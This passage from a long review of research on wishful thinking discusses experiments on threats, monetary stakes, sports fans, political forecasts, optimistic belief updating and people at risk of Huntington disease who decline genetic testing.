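The second prediction, about ambiguity, also held in all four. In the shock experiment the gap was about 2.5 points for easy and medium patches and about 8 points for the hardest. With money at stake on a single patch, the gap was about 9 points larger for hard patches than for easy ones. A constant pull towards the harmless answer would produce some of this difference, because a gentle pull only changes answers that people are unsure of, and hard patches produce more of those. But in a standard model of noisy perception, a pull that produces a 2.4-point gap on the easy patches in the shock experiment would produce a gap of only about 3 points on the hardest,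 so a constant pull can't account for most of the difference.

The experiments did not clearly support the third prediction, that a higher payment for accuracy would reduce the gap for participants as a whole. Engelmann and colleagues multiplied the accuracy payment by 20 in the shock experiment, by 80 in the next and by 200 in the other two, but the gap did not clearly shrink in any of the four. In the second experiment, it was 16.6 points at the low payment and 17.0 at the high one.

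One could defend the formula by supposing that λ is very large. If λ were 100, raising the prize from €1 to €20 would cut the gap by less than a tenth, which an experiment could easily miss. The fourth prediction is harder to defend, because the formula makes the gap proportional to Z whatever the value of λ. In the second experiment, the £5 losses were fifty times as large as the 10p losses, but the gap was only about 2.7 points larger for the £5 losses, which could easily be chance.

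Losing £5 may not feel fifty times as bad as losing 10p, since people lost a fifth of their starting money in either case (£5 of £25, or 10p of 50p). But they were more anxious about the large losses, rating their anxiety at 4.15 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.39 for the small ones. The formula therefore predicts a noticeably larger gap when the losses are large. Caplin and Leahy's model and Mayraz's have the same problem, because in both, bias grows with the stakes.

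*Making the future too bright* (2024), the University of Amsterdam's announcement of the results, states that people are more likely to be overly optimistic the more insecurity and anxiety their situation involves. The experiments support this for insecurity, if insecurity means ambiguity. For anxiety, they show that a threat produces wishful thinking, but not that a bigger threat produces more of it.

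### When a bigger bonus helps

Higher bonuses seem to have made people try harder. When the bonus was high, they took about 4 per cent longer to answer in the second experiment and about 17 per cent longer in the dot experiment, and they said that they concentrated harder. In the first three experiments this extra effort didn't make them more accurate, probably because the patch had already vanished and they couldn't examine it any further.

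Engelmann and colleagues designed the dot experiment so that participants could do better by trying harder. The 100 dots stayed on the screen for up to 40 seconds, with 51 to 54 of them in the more common colour, so anyone patient enough could count them. Afterwards, 9 per cent of participants said they had always counted, 38 per cent said they sometimes had and 53 per cent said they never had. Their response times support these answers, averaging 14.4 seconds for those who always counted, 6.0 for those who sometimes did and 3.1 for those who never did.

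People who always counted were right 88 per cent of the time and showed no clear wishful thinking, since counting left them with little doubt. Among those who never counted, the gap was about 8 points at either bonus. Those who sometimes counted did respond to the bonus. In the 2022 version of the paper, Engelmann and colleagues put this group's gap at about 12 points with the low bonus and 8 with the high one.

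So money seems to reduce wishful thinking by getting people to look more carefully, which leaves them less room to fool themselves. This conclusion is less secure than the others because Engelmann and colleagues' preregistered plan did not mention dividing people by whether they counted. The plan was to test whether the bonus reduced the gap for everybody, which it did not clearly do. People also chose for themselves whether to count, so those who did may differ in other ways. Strueder and colleagues concluded in a 2026 preprint that actively searching for information can support motivated bias as well as constrain it.

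To fit all these results, Engelmann and colleagues proposed a second model, in which people can fool themselves freely up to a limit that depends on how clear the evidence is. If someone can shift her belief by at most 4 points on a hard pattern, her gap is 8 points. As long as she would like to shift her belief further than that, neither a larger bonus nor a larger loss changes the gap. A bonus matters only if it leads her to get clearer evidence, which lowers the limit.

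Engelmann and colleagues built this model after seeing the data, so its fit is only a weak test of it. If the model is right, self-deception is more like a reflex than a calculation, and it could easily do people more harm than the comfort does them good, because it doesn't weaken when mistakes become expensive.

The mistakes in these experiments cost people little money. For the second experiment, Engelmann and colleagues estimated that wishful thinking cost about 87p when the bonus was £8, by comparing answers to dangerous patterns with answers in rounds where nobody could lose anything. That estimate leaves out the harmless patterns, on which the same bias made people more accurate. Over both kinds of pattern together, accuracy was only 2.7 percentage points lower than in the safe rounds, which reduces the cost to about 22p.

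### Some people do it more than others

Because each person did dozens of trials or more, Engelmann and colleagues could measure the gap for individuals as well as for the group. Most people leaned towards the harmless answer, but some leaned the other way. To test whether these differences were more than chance, the researchers compared each person's gap in one half of the trials with their gap in the other half. A correlation of 1 would mean that people kept exactly the same ranking in both halves, and 0 would mean that the gap in one half did not help predict the gap in the other.

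In the three online experiments, people's wishful thinking on odd-numbered trials correlated with their wishful thinking on even-numbered trials at between 0.46 and 0.64. The correlation between the first and second halves of the experiment was between 0.35 and 0.44. People's skill at the task was only slightly more consistent. Wishful thinking was therefore fairly stable within one sitting, but the experiments did not retest anyone a month later.

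Actual shocks and losses did not affect how wishful people were on later trials. In the shock experiment, the gap was more than twice as large in the first half as in the second, perhaps because people got used to the shocks, though this difference could be due to chance. In the experiment with eight patches, the gap grew over time.

People who concentrated harder had smaller gaps, and people who felt more anxious had somewhat larger ones. Defensive pessimists also tended to have smaller gaps, but this was clear only after Engelmann and colleagues left out participants who found the instructions difficult. All of these links are weak, and together they account for less than a tenth of the variation between people.

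### The same money as a loss or a gain

The fifth experiment, in 2023, tested whether losses affect wishful thinking differently from gains. Half of the 600 participants started with £16 and lost 50p each time a particular kind of patch appeared. The other half started with nothing and gained 50p each time a particular kind appeared. Over 32 trials, both groups could expect to end up with £8, with the same chances of doing better or worse. Participants also earned £1 if their answer on one randomly chosen trial was correct.

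People facing losses were about 14 points more accurate on harmless patches than on costly ones. People facing gains were about 5 points less accurate on patches that paid than on those that didn't, the opposite of what we would expect if they had been equally wishful.

Engelmann and colleagues suggest that some people in the gain version were pessimistic because they were insuring themselves. Someone who answers "no gain" and is right will be disappointed, but may win the £1 bonus as consolation. In support of this, the pessimism was small and not statistically clear among people who said they liked risk. But only one trial in 32 could pay the bonus, so the insurance was worth only about 3p on average for a correct answer. The pessimism also faded among people who reported strong emotions, which suggests that hope still had some effect. In the loss version, insurance would have meant answering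 "loss", so people there were wishful despite any urge to hedge.

Losses may matter more because they make people anxious. The group facing losses reported more anxiety, at 3.32 out of 5 against 2.88, and less excitement. But this difference in anxiety was small, while the groups' gaps in accuracy differed by about 19 points. In the second experiment, raising the loss from 10p to £5 increased anxiety by 0.76 points but hardly changed the gap. A five-point scale is crude, and the effect of anxiety may not grow with its intensity. Still, something else about losses could be responsible, and Engelmann and colleagues call anxiety only a plausible driver. They suggest that future experiments measure it physically.

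Most earlier experiments had offered people prizes, which may be why their results were so mixed.

### Other explanations

People might choose the harmless answer because they feel that choosing the dangerous one will bring on the shock. The instructions stressed that it wouldn't, and quiz questions checked that participants had understood. At the end of the first three online experiments, 81 per cent correctly said that only the patterns and the designated loss category determined the losses. Their average gap was 8.3 points, not clearly different from the 9.7 points among the rest. This check doesn't settle the matter, because someone can know that touching wood does nothing and still do it. The fifth experiment provides better evidence, because a superstitious person should also press the key for a gain in the hope of bringing one about, and people leaned the other way.

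Panic can't fully explain why people recognised harmless patterns more accurately than dangerous ones. Someone who sees a dangerous pattern and panics may press the wrong key without believing anything comforting. But panic should be worst when the danger is obvious, and the gap in accuracy was smallest for the clearest patterns. Panic also can't explain why people got better at recognising harmless patterns when they had something to lose. In the second experiment, accuracy was 71 per cent when there was nothing to lose. When there was, it rose to 77 per cent for harmless patterns and fell to 60 per cent for dangerous ones. In the dot experiment, accuracy was about 76 per cent with nothing to lose, 80 per cent for harmless patterns and 71 per cent for dangerous ones. The fall was larger than the rise in the second experiment, so fear may have added a little confusion there.

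A rational person could also make more mistakes about one pattern than the other. She might pay attention in a way that catches nearly all the harmless patches but misses some of the dangerous ones, and then allow for this when judging how likely each is. If she did so correctly, her belief that she had seen a dangerous patch would average 50 per cent over many trials, because half of the patches were dangerous. (The job applicants' beliefs averaged 30 per cent for the same reason.) In the shock experiment the average was 48.6 per cent, an error that is small but too consistent to be chance.

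The psychologists Melnikoff and Strohminger argued in 2024 that wishful updating can still follow Bayes' rule if people treat their own emotional reactions as information. In *A Comment on "Bayesianism and Wishful Thinking are Compatible"*, Borghi and Shankar (2025) reanalysed three of Melnikoff and Strohminger's five experiments, adding back participants who had failed attention checks, and the findings held. Data for the fourth experiment were missing, and Borghi and Shankar could only partly reproduce the fifth. If feelings work like this, someone might take relief as a sign that the patch was harmless. That would describe how wishful thinking happens more than it would cast doubt on it, because the feeling would still lead her to a wrong answer that she was paid to avoid.

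### From flashed patterns to real decisions

Few studies show as clearly as these that a threat caused a false belief. These experiments show much less about decisions, because the only choice people had was which key to press. Outside the laboratory, a frightened person can often do something about the danger, such as see a doctor or sell her shares. Wishful thinking might be more harmful there, because she may fail to act. It might also be rarer, because someone who can remove a threat has less need to imagine it away. Engelmann and colleagues suggest testing this in future experiments by letting people pay to avert the bad outcome.

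The size of the effect is also unlikely to carry over. Engelmann and colleagues acknowledge this, since it varied widely even among their own experiments. They compare their tasks to reading mammograms, which also involves recognising difficult patterns, and note that researchers celebrate improvements of a few percentage points in radiologists' accuracy. The comparison shows that a few points can matter, but the radiologist's own health is not at stake. A patient deciding whether to mention a lump is a closer match, although she has weeks to think and can ask other people.

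Joël van der Weele, one of the researchers, says in the university's announcement that people become too hopeful about climate change, turbulent financial markets and their own health. The experiments make this claim more plausible but don't test it. However, the 2022 version of the paper compared the gaps people showed in the laboratory with their worry about climate change and found no clear link.

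No other team seems to have repeated the experiments yet, although anyone can reanalyse the results using *Data and Code for "Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking"* (2024). Engelmann and colleagues had run an earlier version of the shock experiment on 50 people, but reran it because a programming error had left the difficulty of the patches unbalanced. After adjusting for difficulty, they found a gap of 3.7 points in the earlier version too.

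*Motivated Beliefs Under Delayed Uncertainty Resolution* (Cordes, Friedrichsen and Schudy, 2025) studied a longer wait. Participants received imperfect feedback on their rank in a reasoning test and learned their true rank four weeks later. Earlier experiments had found that people update optimistically if they expect never to learn the truth, but not if they will learn it immediately. With the four-week delay, participants updated asymmetrically. They were protecting their pride, though, rather than waiting for something painful.

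An earlier experiment by the same team is closer to both dread and real decisions. Cordes, Friedrichsen and Schudy (2024) had people complete a tedious task of unknown length over four weeks. Those with more scope for motivated reasoning became more optimistic about the work, which caused them to put more of it off. Because the bias came from what people remembered, the researchers warn that procrastination may continue even after people have had the chance to learn how long the task is.

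## Prizes, favourite teams and good news: the disputed evidence

Engelmann and colleagues found wishful thinking when people stood to lose money, but not when they stood to gain it. Most other studies have looked at outcomes people hope for, and their results conflict. Sports fans overrate their teams even when researchers pay them well to be accurate. Experiments that randomly assign people a stake in an outcome have produced one clear case of wishful thinking, one result in the opposite direction and several null results. The claim that people learn more from good news than from bad is the most contested, because the usual test can produce the same pattern even when the news is neither good nor bad.

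### Guessing what you would like

*The influence of outcome desirability on optimism*, a 2007 review by the psychologists Krizan and Windschitl, pooled the experiments that had varied how much people wanted an outcome. Desire shifted people's yes-or-no predictions of whether the outcome would happen, but its effect on the probabilities they stated was doubtful.

Much of the support for wishful thinking came from a card game that the psychologist Irwin used in 1953. The experimenter tells a player how many of ten cards are marked, and asks her to predict whether a card drawn at random will be marked. In some rounds the player wins something if the card is marked, and in others she loses something. People predict a marked card more often when they would win from it.

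Suppose five of the ten cards carry a mark. The player knows the chance of drawing one is one half, so she may as well guess the card she would like. If the experimenter asked her for a probability, she would say 50 per cent. Windschitl, Krizan and colleagues called this biased guessing and supported the idea with five experiments in 2010. If they are right, many of the "optimists" in the card game had accurate beliefs.

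Vosgerau (2010), in *How prevalent is wishful thinking?*, offered another reason for the mixed results. Having a stake in an outcome is exciting, and people may mistake that excitement for a sign that the outcome is likely. Both hoped-for and feared outcomes would then seem more likely, and the two errors could cancel out in an average. But de Molière and Harris (2016) could not reproduce the effect, and their analysis of the combined data favoured no effect.

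### Farmers and bakers

Mayraz's price-forecasting experiment is a better test, because it paid people for accurate forecasts and gave different people opposite wishes about the same evidence. The participants were 145 Oxford students, none studying economics, finance or business. Each saw 12 charts labelled as wheat prices and predicted the price on a later day. The charts actually showed old share prices, which Mayraz had rescaled to lie between £4,000 and £16,000.

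In half the sessions, all the students were "farmers", who in most sessions earned £1 for every £1,000 by which the price ended above £4,000. In the other half, they were all "bakers", who had to buy the wheat and earned £1 for every £1,000 by which the price ended below £16,000. Everyone could also earn an accuracy bonus of up to £1, £2 or £5, depending on the session. The computer picked one chart at random to determine each student's pay.

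Farmers predicted prices £452 higher than bakers did, or about 4 per cent of the possible range, when 13 students who admitted to shading their predictions on purpose were excluded. With everyone included, farmers predicted £10,118 on average and bakers £9,728, a gap of £390, Mayraz reported in 2013. Both gaps are too large to be explained by chance. The stakes were small, though, since a £452 rise in the price of wheat was worth 45p to a farmer.

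Biased guessing could produce a gap like this if students thought the task was hopeless and simply named a price they liked. If so, the gap should have been largest among the students with the least confidence in their predictions. Mayraz instead found a gap of £628 among the more confident students and £276 among the less confident. The gap was also larger among students who believed that people can predict market prices (£613 against £292). Both differences could be due to chance, so they count against the guessing explanation without ruling it out.

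The gap was £298 when the top bonus was £1, £569 when it was £2 and £645 when it was £5. Under Brunnermeier and Parker's model, the gap should have been half as large at £2 as at £1, and a fifth as large at £5.

Mayraz gave everyone in a session the same role, which is a weakness of the design. There were only six sessions of farmers and six of bakers, so if the students in some sessions happened to expect higher prices than those in others, this would look like an effect of the role.

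Huseynov, Taylor and Martinez (2022), in *Farmers and Bakers*, tried to replicate the result with 181 people recruited online: 62 farmers, 55 bakers and 64 people with no role. They found a gap of about the same size in the opposite direction, with bakers predicting prices $427 higher than farmers did. Compared with people with no role, bakers predicted prices $189 higher and farmers $238 lower, so each group leaned towards the price that would hurt it.

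This result may not contradict the earlier one, because Huseynov and colleagues changed a good deal. They used 20 charts built from the share prices of agricultural firms, and paid $10 for a prediction within $50 of the right answer, on a scale from $500 to $16,000. More importantly, they mention this bonus and an $8 fee for taking part, but no share of the farmer's or baker's profit. If they paid no such share, participants had no real reason to want a high or low price. The roles may just have made people cautious, as when a real farmer budgets for a poor price. That would explain the reversal, and the experiment would then be little evidence about the effect of desire.

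Farmers who said they liked taking risks did make higher predictions, and Huseynov and colleagues conclude that only such people are optimistic. The evidence is thin because it comes from splitting an already small sample.

In another of their experiments, cattle producers watched videos of 18 bulls and predicted what each would sell for, in the role of either buyer or seller. The producers were optimistic, except when they also saw figures on how each bull's calves were likely to turn out. Mayraz's model and Caplin and Leahy's would both predict this result.

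Other researchers have found little evidence of wishful thinking. In *Testing models of belief bias*, Coutts found it in only one of three tasks. In *Can wishful thinking explain evidence for overconfidence?*, Gneezy, Hoffman and colleagues copied the usual overconfidence experiments but made the outcome independent of how well people performed. They saw signs of wishful thinking only among the most optimistic participants. In *Desirability and information processing*, Gotthard-Real (2017) expected people to favour good news about an event they wanted, but found that they did not.

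Barron (2021, *Belief updating*) ran perhaps the cleanest of these tests. Participants learned the exact starting probability of two possible states, then received a series of clues and updated their estimate after each one. In some rounds both states paid the same, and in others one paid more. On average, participants revised their estimates roughly as Bayes' rule prescribes, and they did not give more weight to clues favouring the better-paid state.

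Barron and Mayraz could both be right. Barron's participants knew the starting odds, so anyone good at arithmetic could work out the answer, while Mayraz's students had to interpret a wobbly line on a chart. Mayraz sets aside cases where people know the probabilities or can easily calculate them. Most business decisions are more like reading the chart. A prize can probably bias a forecast when the evidence is vague, but the best evidence for this is a single experiment on 145 students, which nobody has closely repeated.

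### Football fans and voters

Football fans care far more about a match than students do about 45p. In *Is optimism real?* (2012), the psychologists Simmons and Massey asked fans of American professional football to predict the winner of one game. About half predicted a game involving their favourite team, and the rest predicted a game between two teams they had no feelings about. Simmons and Massey promised some participants $5 for a correct answer and others $50.

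Fans were much more likely than neutral people to predict that the fans' team would win, even when a correct prediction earned $50. The optimism was also strong among people whose later answers suggested that they believed their predictions.

One objection is that the fans were not randomly assigned their teams, so they might have overrated them for reasons other than hope. Massey, Simmons and Armor had partly addressed this a year earlier by collecting fans' predictions every week of the 2008 season. The fans earned money for accuracy and saw the results each week, yet they were as optimistic after four months as after four weeks. The researchers also compared games in which the fans' preferences differed, and concluded that desire caused the bias.

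Loyalty is harder to rule out. Morewedge, Tang and Larrick found in two of their studies that more than 45 per cent of college sports fans turned down a free $5 bet against their own team, even though they could only have gained by accepting. A fan that loyal might back her team for $50 while privately expecting it to lose. Answers to the follow-up questions suggest that many of Simmons and Massey's fans weren't doing this, but people who want to seem loyal may answer those questions loyally too.

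Still, fans' optimism is one of the firmer findings about hoped-for outcomes. It has persisted despite large payments and a season of feedback, which cannot be said of most of the other findings.

Money does seem to have some effect on political forecasts. For *Motivated Forecasts*, Marino Fages (2024) surveyed 1,162 students and former students of a public university in Argentina in the week before the first round of the 2023 presidential election. They forecast inflation, unemployment, and the official and black-market prices of the US dollar under each candidate who might win. Lower numbers were better for everyone, whatever their politics.

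All of them had a chance of winning one of thirty $100 prizes. Half could improve their chances by forecasting the economy accurately, and the other half by being right about unrelated things such as football results and the weather.

People thought the economy would do better under the candidate they supported. Those who were not paid for accurate economic forecasts expected the black-market dollar to cost 471 pesos more if their least favourite candidate won than if their favourite did. Paying for accuracy cut this gap by about 110 pesos. It also cut the distance between each person's highest and lowest forecasts by 170 pesos, or 28 per cent. The gaps for inflation and unemployment shrank less, and mostly by amounts that could be due to chance.

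The payments mainly made people less gloomy about the candidates they opposed, without making them less hopeful about their own. So some of what looked like wishful thinking about a favourite was hostility towards the others.

Most of the gap remained, and some of it may be honest disagreement. People often support a candidate because they think he or she will run the economy well, in which case the forecast produced the wish. Marino Fages's payments can show that part of the gap came from careless or insincere answers, but not how much of the rest comes from desire.

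One possible reason money helps voters but not fans is that voters can improve their answers with more effort. Those who could earn a reward for accurate economic forecasts spent 31 seconds longer on the questions, and slower respondents had smaller gaps. Engelmann and colleagues saw the same pattern when some participants counted the dots on the screen. A fan who has followed her team all season has less to gain from thinking for another half a minute.

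People can also be too hopeful about events in which they have no obvious stake. *Crowds Believe in You* (2026) reports that online prediction markets, where people trade on whether something will happen, overestimate how often people achieve their goals. People other than those with the goals can also trade, so part of the error may come from traders ignoring the delays and setbacks that derail most plans.

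### Good news about misfortunes

A person could also become too optimistic gradually, through asymmetric updating, which means responding more to good news than to bad. Sharot, Korn and Dolan tested for this in *How unrealistic optimism is maintained in the face of reality* (2011). They asked 19 people in a brain scanner to estimate their chances of suffering each of 80 misfortunes, such as a serious illness or a burglary. After each estimate, participants saw how often that misfortune happens to people in similar circumstances. They then estimated all their chances again.

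Someone who had guessed 40 per cent and then saw a figure of 30 had received good news, while someone who had guessed 20 had received bad news. People moved their guesses further towards the true figure after good news than after bad. The researchers also found that parts of the frontal brain tracked bad news less well than good.

Many others have repeated the procedure. *Motivated Beliefs and Anticipation of Uncertainty Resolution* (Drobner, 2020) lists 15 studies by psychologists and neuroscientists, of which 14 found this pattern. But the studies all use much the same method and many share authors, so a flaw in the method would undermine most of them.

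Shah, Harris and colleagues argued in *A pessimistic view of optimistic belief updating* (2016) that the task is flawed because participants are shown the average risk but estimate their own. A participant may have good reasons to think her risk is lower, and those reasons still hold after she learns the average.

Take a woman who correctly believes that her healthy habits halve her odds of every illness. She has no bias, and she revises exactly as Bayes' rule requires:

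| Illness | Average risk she assumes | Her first estimate for herself | Average risk she is shown | Her correct new estimate | How the experiment counts the news |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 25% | 20% | 11% | Good, by 5 points |
| B | 20% | 11% | 40% | 25% | Bad, by 29 points |
| C | 30% | 18% | 25% | 14% | Bad, by 7 points |

She changes her estimate by 14 points for both A and B. But the experiment measures the news as the gap between the figure on the screen and her first estimate for herself, so 5 points of good news appear to have moved her by 14 points, and 29 points of bad news by the same amount. She seems to have learned nearly six times as much per point from the good news. For illness C, even the direction of the news is wrong. The true average is lower than she thought, which is good news, and she rightly lowers her estimate, but she is recorded as having become more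 optimistic after bad news.

Shah and colleagues also used simulations to show that unbiased people can generate the usual results. They then ran five experiments, compared participants' revisions with what Bayes' rule required, and found no optimistic updating. They thought every available analysis, including their own, had serious weaknesses.

Garrett and Sharot replied in *Optimistic update bias holds firm* (2017). They argued that Shah and colleagues' experiments had faults of their own and that, once these were corrected, people did learn more from good news than from bad, including news about pleasant events. Pleasant events matter here because the artefact should work in the opposite direction. If the woman in the table rated each of her chances of winning various awards below average, she would seem to learn too much from discouraging figures and so look like a pessimist. Garrett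 and Sharot also applied the Bayesian comparison that Shah and colleagues had recommended, and found that people came closer to Bayes' rule after good news than after bad.

The neuroscientists Kuzmanovic and Rigoux, also in 2017, fixed the problem with illness C by asking people to estimate the average risk as well as their own, which showed whether the news was really good. People still revised their estimates less after bad news than after good news, and their revisions after bad news strayed further from Bayes' rule.

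The defenders can also point to groups in whom the pattern changes. Drobner cites work by Korn and colleagues in which it disappeared among people with clinical depression, and work by Garrett and colleagues in which it shrank when people felt under threat. The result for depressed people could still be a statistical artefact, because the artefact depends on the estimates people start with, and depressed people may well start with different ones. The result for threatened people is also in tension with Engelmann and colleagues' experiments, in which a threat produced wishful thinking.

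The most damaging evidence came later, in *Optimism where there is none* (2022), by Burton, Harris and colleagues. They ran three preregistered versions of the procedure on 300 people in total, using neutral events that nobody would much want or fear. They still found asymmetric updating, which hope cannot explain when the events are neutral. The results also varied across samples and methods of analysis, with no pattern that they could explain.

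So the original method cannot show that people learn more from good news because they want to. Kuzmanovic and Rigoux's version is better and its result may be right, but it would be more convincing if the asymmetry went away when they used neutral events. These studies also generally don't pay participants for accurate answers, so participants lose no money by reporting a comfortable one.

### News about one's own ability

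Nobody knows a participant's true risk of cancer, so nobody can say exactly how far she should revise her estimate of it. Economists avoid this problem by asking about something they can score. Participants take an intelligence test, estimate how likely they are to have done well, receive an informative but inconclusive hint, and estimate it again. The experimenter knows how reliable the hint was and can calculate the correct revision.

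Eil and Rao, in *The Good News-Bad News Effect* (2011), studied how people revise their beliefs about their own intelligence and their physical attractiveness, as rated by other participants. People received hints, each telling them whether they ranked above or below another member of their group. They followed Bayes' rule fairly closely after good news, but after bad news their revisions were erratic and depended little on how strong the news was. Bad news also made them reluctant to learn more. When the ranking had no personal meaning, good and bad news had similar effects.

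Möbius and colleagues, in *Managing Self-Confidence* (2022), tracked the beliefs of 656 undergraduates about whether they had scored in the top half on a quiz. Each student received several messages, each with a 75 per cent chance of being right. Someone who starts at 50 per cent should go up to 75 after one good message or down to 25 after one bad one. The students adjusted their beliefs too little in both directions, but adjusted them more after good messages. Both errors were much smaller in a version where their intelligence was not at issue.

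These two studies are the best evidence for asymmetric updating, but other studies found different results. Of eight such studies by economists on Drobner's list, only these two found plain optimism. Two found that people gave more weight to bad news, and three found no asymmetry. In the eighth, Zimmermann found no asymmetry at first, but people became optimistic later as they suppressed the bad feedback. There is similar evidence about managers' memories. In 2023, Cavalan, de Gardelle and Vergnaud also found no asymmetry.

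*Good News and Bad News are Still News* (Coutts, 2017) is one of the two studies that found the opposite asymmetry. Coutts compared news about ability, news about money and news that did not matter to the participants. The published version reports the same pattern for all three, so desire did not cause it. The results of Burton and colleagues support the same conclusion, though the bias in their study ran the other way.

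### When the truth is on its way

Drobner suspected that the studies differ because only some participants expect to learn the truth soon. People estimating their lifetime risk of cancer know that the experiment will not tell them whether they will get it, but people who have just taken a test may expect to see their score before they go home, so they would get little pleasure from briefly believing that they did well.

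To test this, Drobner had 200 people solve puzzles like those in an intelligence test, placed them in groups of four and asked how likely they thought they were to hold each rank in their group. Half then learned that they would see their true rank at the end, and the rest that they never would. Everyone then found out whether they had beaten one randomly chosen member of their group and gave their probabilities again, with payments that rewarded honest answers.

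Suppose someone starts with no idea of her rank and gives each of the four places a 25 per cent chance, so that her expected rank is 2.5. If she beat the other person, she can't be fourth, and first place is now the most likely. Bayes' rule gives her a 50 per cent chance of being first, 33 of being second and 17 of being third, and her expected rank improves to 1.67. Bad news should move her just as far the other way. The table applies Drobner's estimates to such a person, along with those of Batmanov and Grigoryeva (2023), in *Motivated Beliefs & Anticipation of Uncertainty Resolution*, who reanalysed the data:

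| | Places gained after good news | Places lost after bad news |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Will never learn rank (100 people) | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| Will learn rank (100 people) | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Will never learn rank, impossible answers excluded (59 people) | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Will learn rank, impossible answers excluded (54 people) | 0.89 | 0.99 |

The second and third rows match what Drobner expected. People who would never learn the truth responded more to good news than to bad, and people who would soon learn it responded about equally to both. The first group also seemed to protect themselves by playing down the test, since those who got bad news rated it as less important for success at university and at work than those who got good news did. In the other group, the news made no clear difference to these ratings.

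The bias was small, however. Participants who would never learn their rank had an average final expected rank of 2.38, compared with 2.42 under Bayes' rule, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Batmanov and Grigoryeva reproduced all of Drobner's results and found no errors in the code. They also found that 87 of the 200 participants had given an impossible answer, thinking they might be last after beating somebody or first after losing to somebody. Without these participants, the asymmetry on Drobner's own measure, which looks at how closely people's revisions follow the strength of the news, was about half as large and no longer statistically clear. For the undecided person in the table, it disappears.

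Dropping these people may not be fair either, because a wishful thinker might keep hoping for first place after losing to somebody. Among people who would never learn their rank, 25 of the 50 who got bad news made this mistake, while 16 of the 50 who got good news made the opposite one. Among people who would learn their rank, 23 of 50 made each mistake. So Batmanov and Grigoryeva may have removed some of the bias along with the confusion. The numbers are too small to settle this, and Batmanov and Grigoryeva say their check does not invalidate Drobner's finding.

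Drobner tested only cases where people learned the truth at once or never, while most real decisions fall somewhere between. Someone who enrols on a degree will find out whether it was worth it, but not for years. Cordes and colleagues found that people still favoured good news when they had to wait four weeks for the truth. They also found self-serving memory among those who saw the task as a reflection on themselves. This supports the idea that expecting to learn the truth much later does little to prevent wishful thinking.

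Older research outside economics is consistent with this. Drobner cites Taylor and Shepperd, who found in 1998 that people became more pessimistic about having a serious medical condition when they would soon get a test result. Drobner also cites a review by Sweeny and Krizan, which describes voters losing confidence in their candidate as election day approaches. The cause could be defensive pessimism, or people may stop indulging a belief that is about to be tested.

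The effect of expecting to learn the truth is therefore plausible but not well established, and it does not seem to hold for every kind of belief. Engelmann and colleagues' participants found out within seconds whether they would get a shock, yet they still misread the patterns. If Drobner is right about beliefs that flatter us, beliefs that ease fear must work differently. A few seconds of false comfort may be better than a few seconds of fear, but a flattering belief about one's intelligence is of little use to someone about to see her score.

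## Declining a conclusive test: people at risk of Huntington disease

The threats in Engelmann and colleagues' experiments lasted seconds, and participants could do nothing about them. People with a parent who has Huntington disease face a threat for decades. Nearly all of them could learn from a blood test whether they will get the disease, but most never take the test. Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2013), in *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing*, argue that not knowing lets people keep believing they are healthy. Their data show that people with early signs of the disease greatly underrate their risk. It is much less clear that wishful thinking is the reason, because the disease itself can stop people from noticing its symptoms.

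### The disease and the test

Huntington disease destroys nerve cells. The first symptoms usually appear between the ages of 30 and 50 and include involuntary movements, impaired thinking and psychiatric problems. Patients need more and more care, and die about 20 years after the disease begins. There is no cure, though medication can ease the movements.

A fault in a single gene, in which a short piece of DNA code repeats too many times, causes Huntington disease. Someone with one affected parent has a 50 per cent chance of inheriting the fault, but the longer she lives without symptoms, the less likely she is to carry it. Of 100 children of affected parents, about 50 carry the fault. On one standard formula, all but six or seven of these carriers have symptoms by their early fifties. About 57 of the 100 are then still well, including the 50 who don't carry the fault, so a person in this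 group has about a 12 per cent risk of carrying it. For people without symptoms, the risk is 37 per cent at 41 to 45 and 4 per cent by the late fifties.

Since 1993, laboratories have been able to count the repeats. People with 40 or more will develop the disease if they live long enough, and people with 35 or fewer won't. Results of 36 to 39 are less certain, and they made up about 4.5 per cent of British results between 2010 and 2014 (Baig, Strong and colleagues, 2016, *22 years of predictive testing for Huntington's disease*). After a bad result, a carrier is still unsure when the disease will start and how fast it will progress (*Exploring mutation carriers' preferences regarding onset and progression of disease predictions*).

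The result can still be very useful. Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2012), in *Limited Life Expectancy, Human Capital and Health Investments*, compared people who took the test before they were 30. Those who learned they carried the Huntington mutation were about 30 percentage points less likely to finish college than those who learned they didn't. Known carriers were also much less likely to quit smoking. In the standard model, people who would change their plans this much should want to know the result, unless the test costs more than the information is worth.

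### Ten years with 1,001 untested people

Oster and colleagues used data from a study that followed 1,001 people in the United States and Canada from 1999. Each had a close relative with the disease, usually a parent, and none had taken the test. About every nine months, they answered questions about their lives and had a neurological examination. The examiner scored their movements and rated how likely it was that they had the disease, from 0 (no abnormalities) to 4 (at least 99 per cent certain). The examiners did not tell participants these ratings.

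About 7 per cent of the participants took the test over the ten years, and about 5 per cent took it before they had any signs of the disease. The laboratory charged $200 to $300, and the total was perhaps twice that with the consultations that most centres require.

People were more likely to take the test if the examiner had seen more signs of the disease, especially if the signs had recently got worse. But those whose risk had fallen because they had stayed healthy into their fifties were no more likely to take it than people in their thirties. Of the participants who acknowledged symptoms, 30 per cent had taken the test once they knew they were ill. In another study, 75 per cent of untested people who noticed symptoms went on to have a confirmatory test.

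Participants also estimated their chance of carrying the fault, from 0 to 100 per cent. Those with few signs put it at about 40 per cent on average. Among those the examiner was at least 99 per cent certain had the disease, the average was 52 per cent, and 11 per cent said they had no chance of carrying the fault. Overall, an extra 10 percentage points of true risk raised people's own estimates by less than one point.

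To see whether these beliefs affected decisions, Oster and colleagues first looked at people who knew their status. Known carriers were more likely than known non-carriers to have retired or made a major change in their finances in the past year, among other things. The researchers then checked which group the untested people resembled. The table shows how many percentage points more common each event was in a year than among people who had tested negative.

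| | Known carriers | Untested, no signs | Untested, strongest signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retired | 5.8 | −0.7 | 3.2 |
| Major financial change | 15.8 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Change in recreation | 11.7 | −4.8 | 1.0 |
| Divorced (if married) | 4.3 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Pregnancy, self or partner (under 40) | 20.0 | 6.2 | 6.0 |
| All five together | 10.2 | −0.6 | 1.9 |

The people in the last column had more than a 90 per cent chance of carrying the fault. If they had acted in proportion to that risk, the figure for all five events together would be about 9 points. It was 1.9, which could be due to chance. Retirement is an exception, since people with the strongest signs were clearly more likely to retire than known non-carriers, though less likely than known carriers. Some may have retired because they were finding work difficult. The pregnancy figures come from a small sample and are too imprecise to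 show much.

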